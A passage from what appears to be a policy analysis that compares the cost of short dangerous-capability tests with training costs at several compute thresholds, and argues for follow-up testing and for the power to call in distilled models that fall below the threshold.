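The cost of the short test limits how low the line can be set. The smaller 100-task test in the earlier example cost at most $50,000. The training costs below again assume H100s running at 40% of their rated speed and rented at $2 an hour.

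| Line (FLOP) | Cost of training a model at the line | Maximum test cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 0.4% |
| 4 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | 0.9% |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 4% |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 36% |

A threshold of 4 × 10^24 would add less than 1% to the cost of a covered model and leave a margin for 100 times the normal inference. A threshold of 10^23 would make testing a heavy burden on small developers, most of whose models are probably harmless. The regulator could pay for these developers' tests or make the tests much shorter.

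A short test will miss some dangerous models, because five attempts are often too few to show a rare success. The regulator should therefore treat partial progress on a dangerous task as a reason for further testing. It should also be able to call in a model below the compute threshold for testing if other evidence suggests it is dangerous, because a distilled model can be capable without much training compute of its own.
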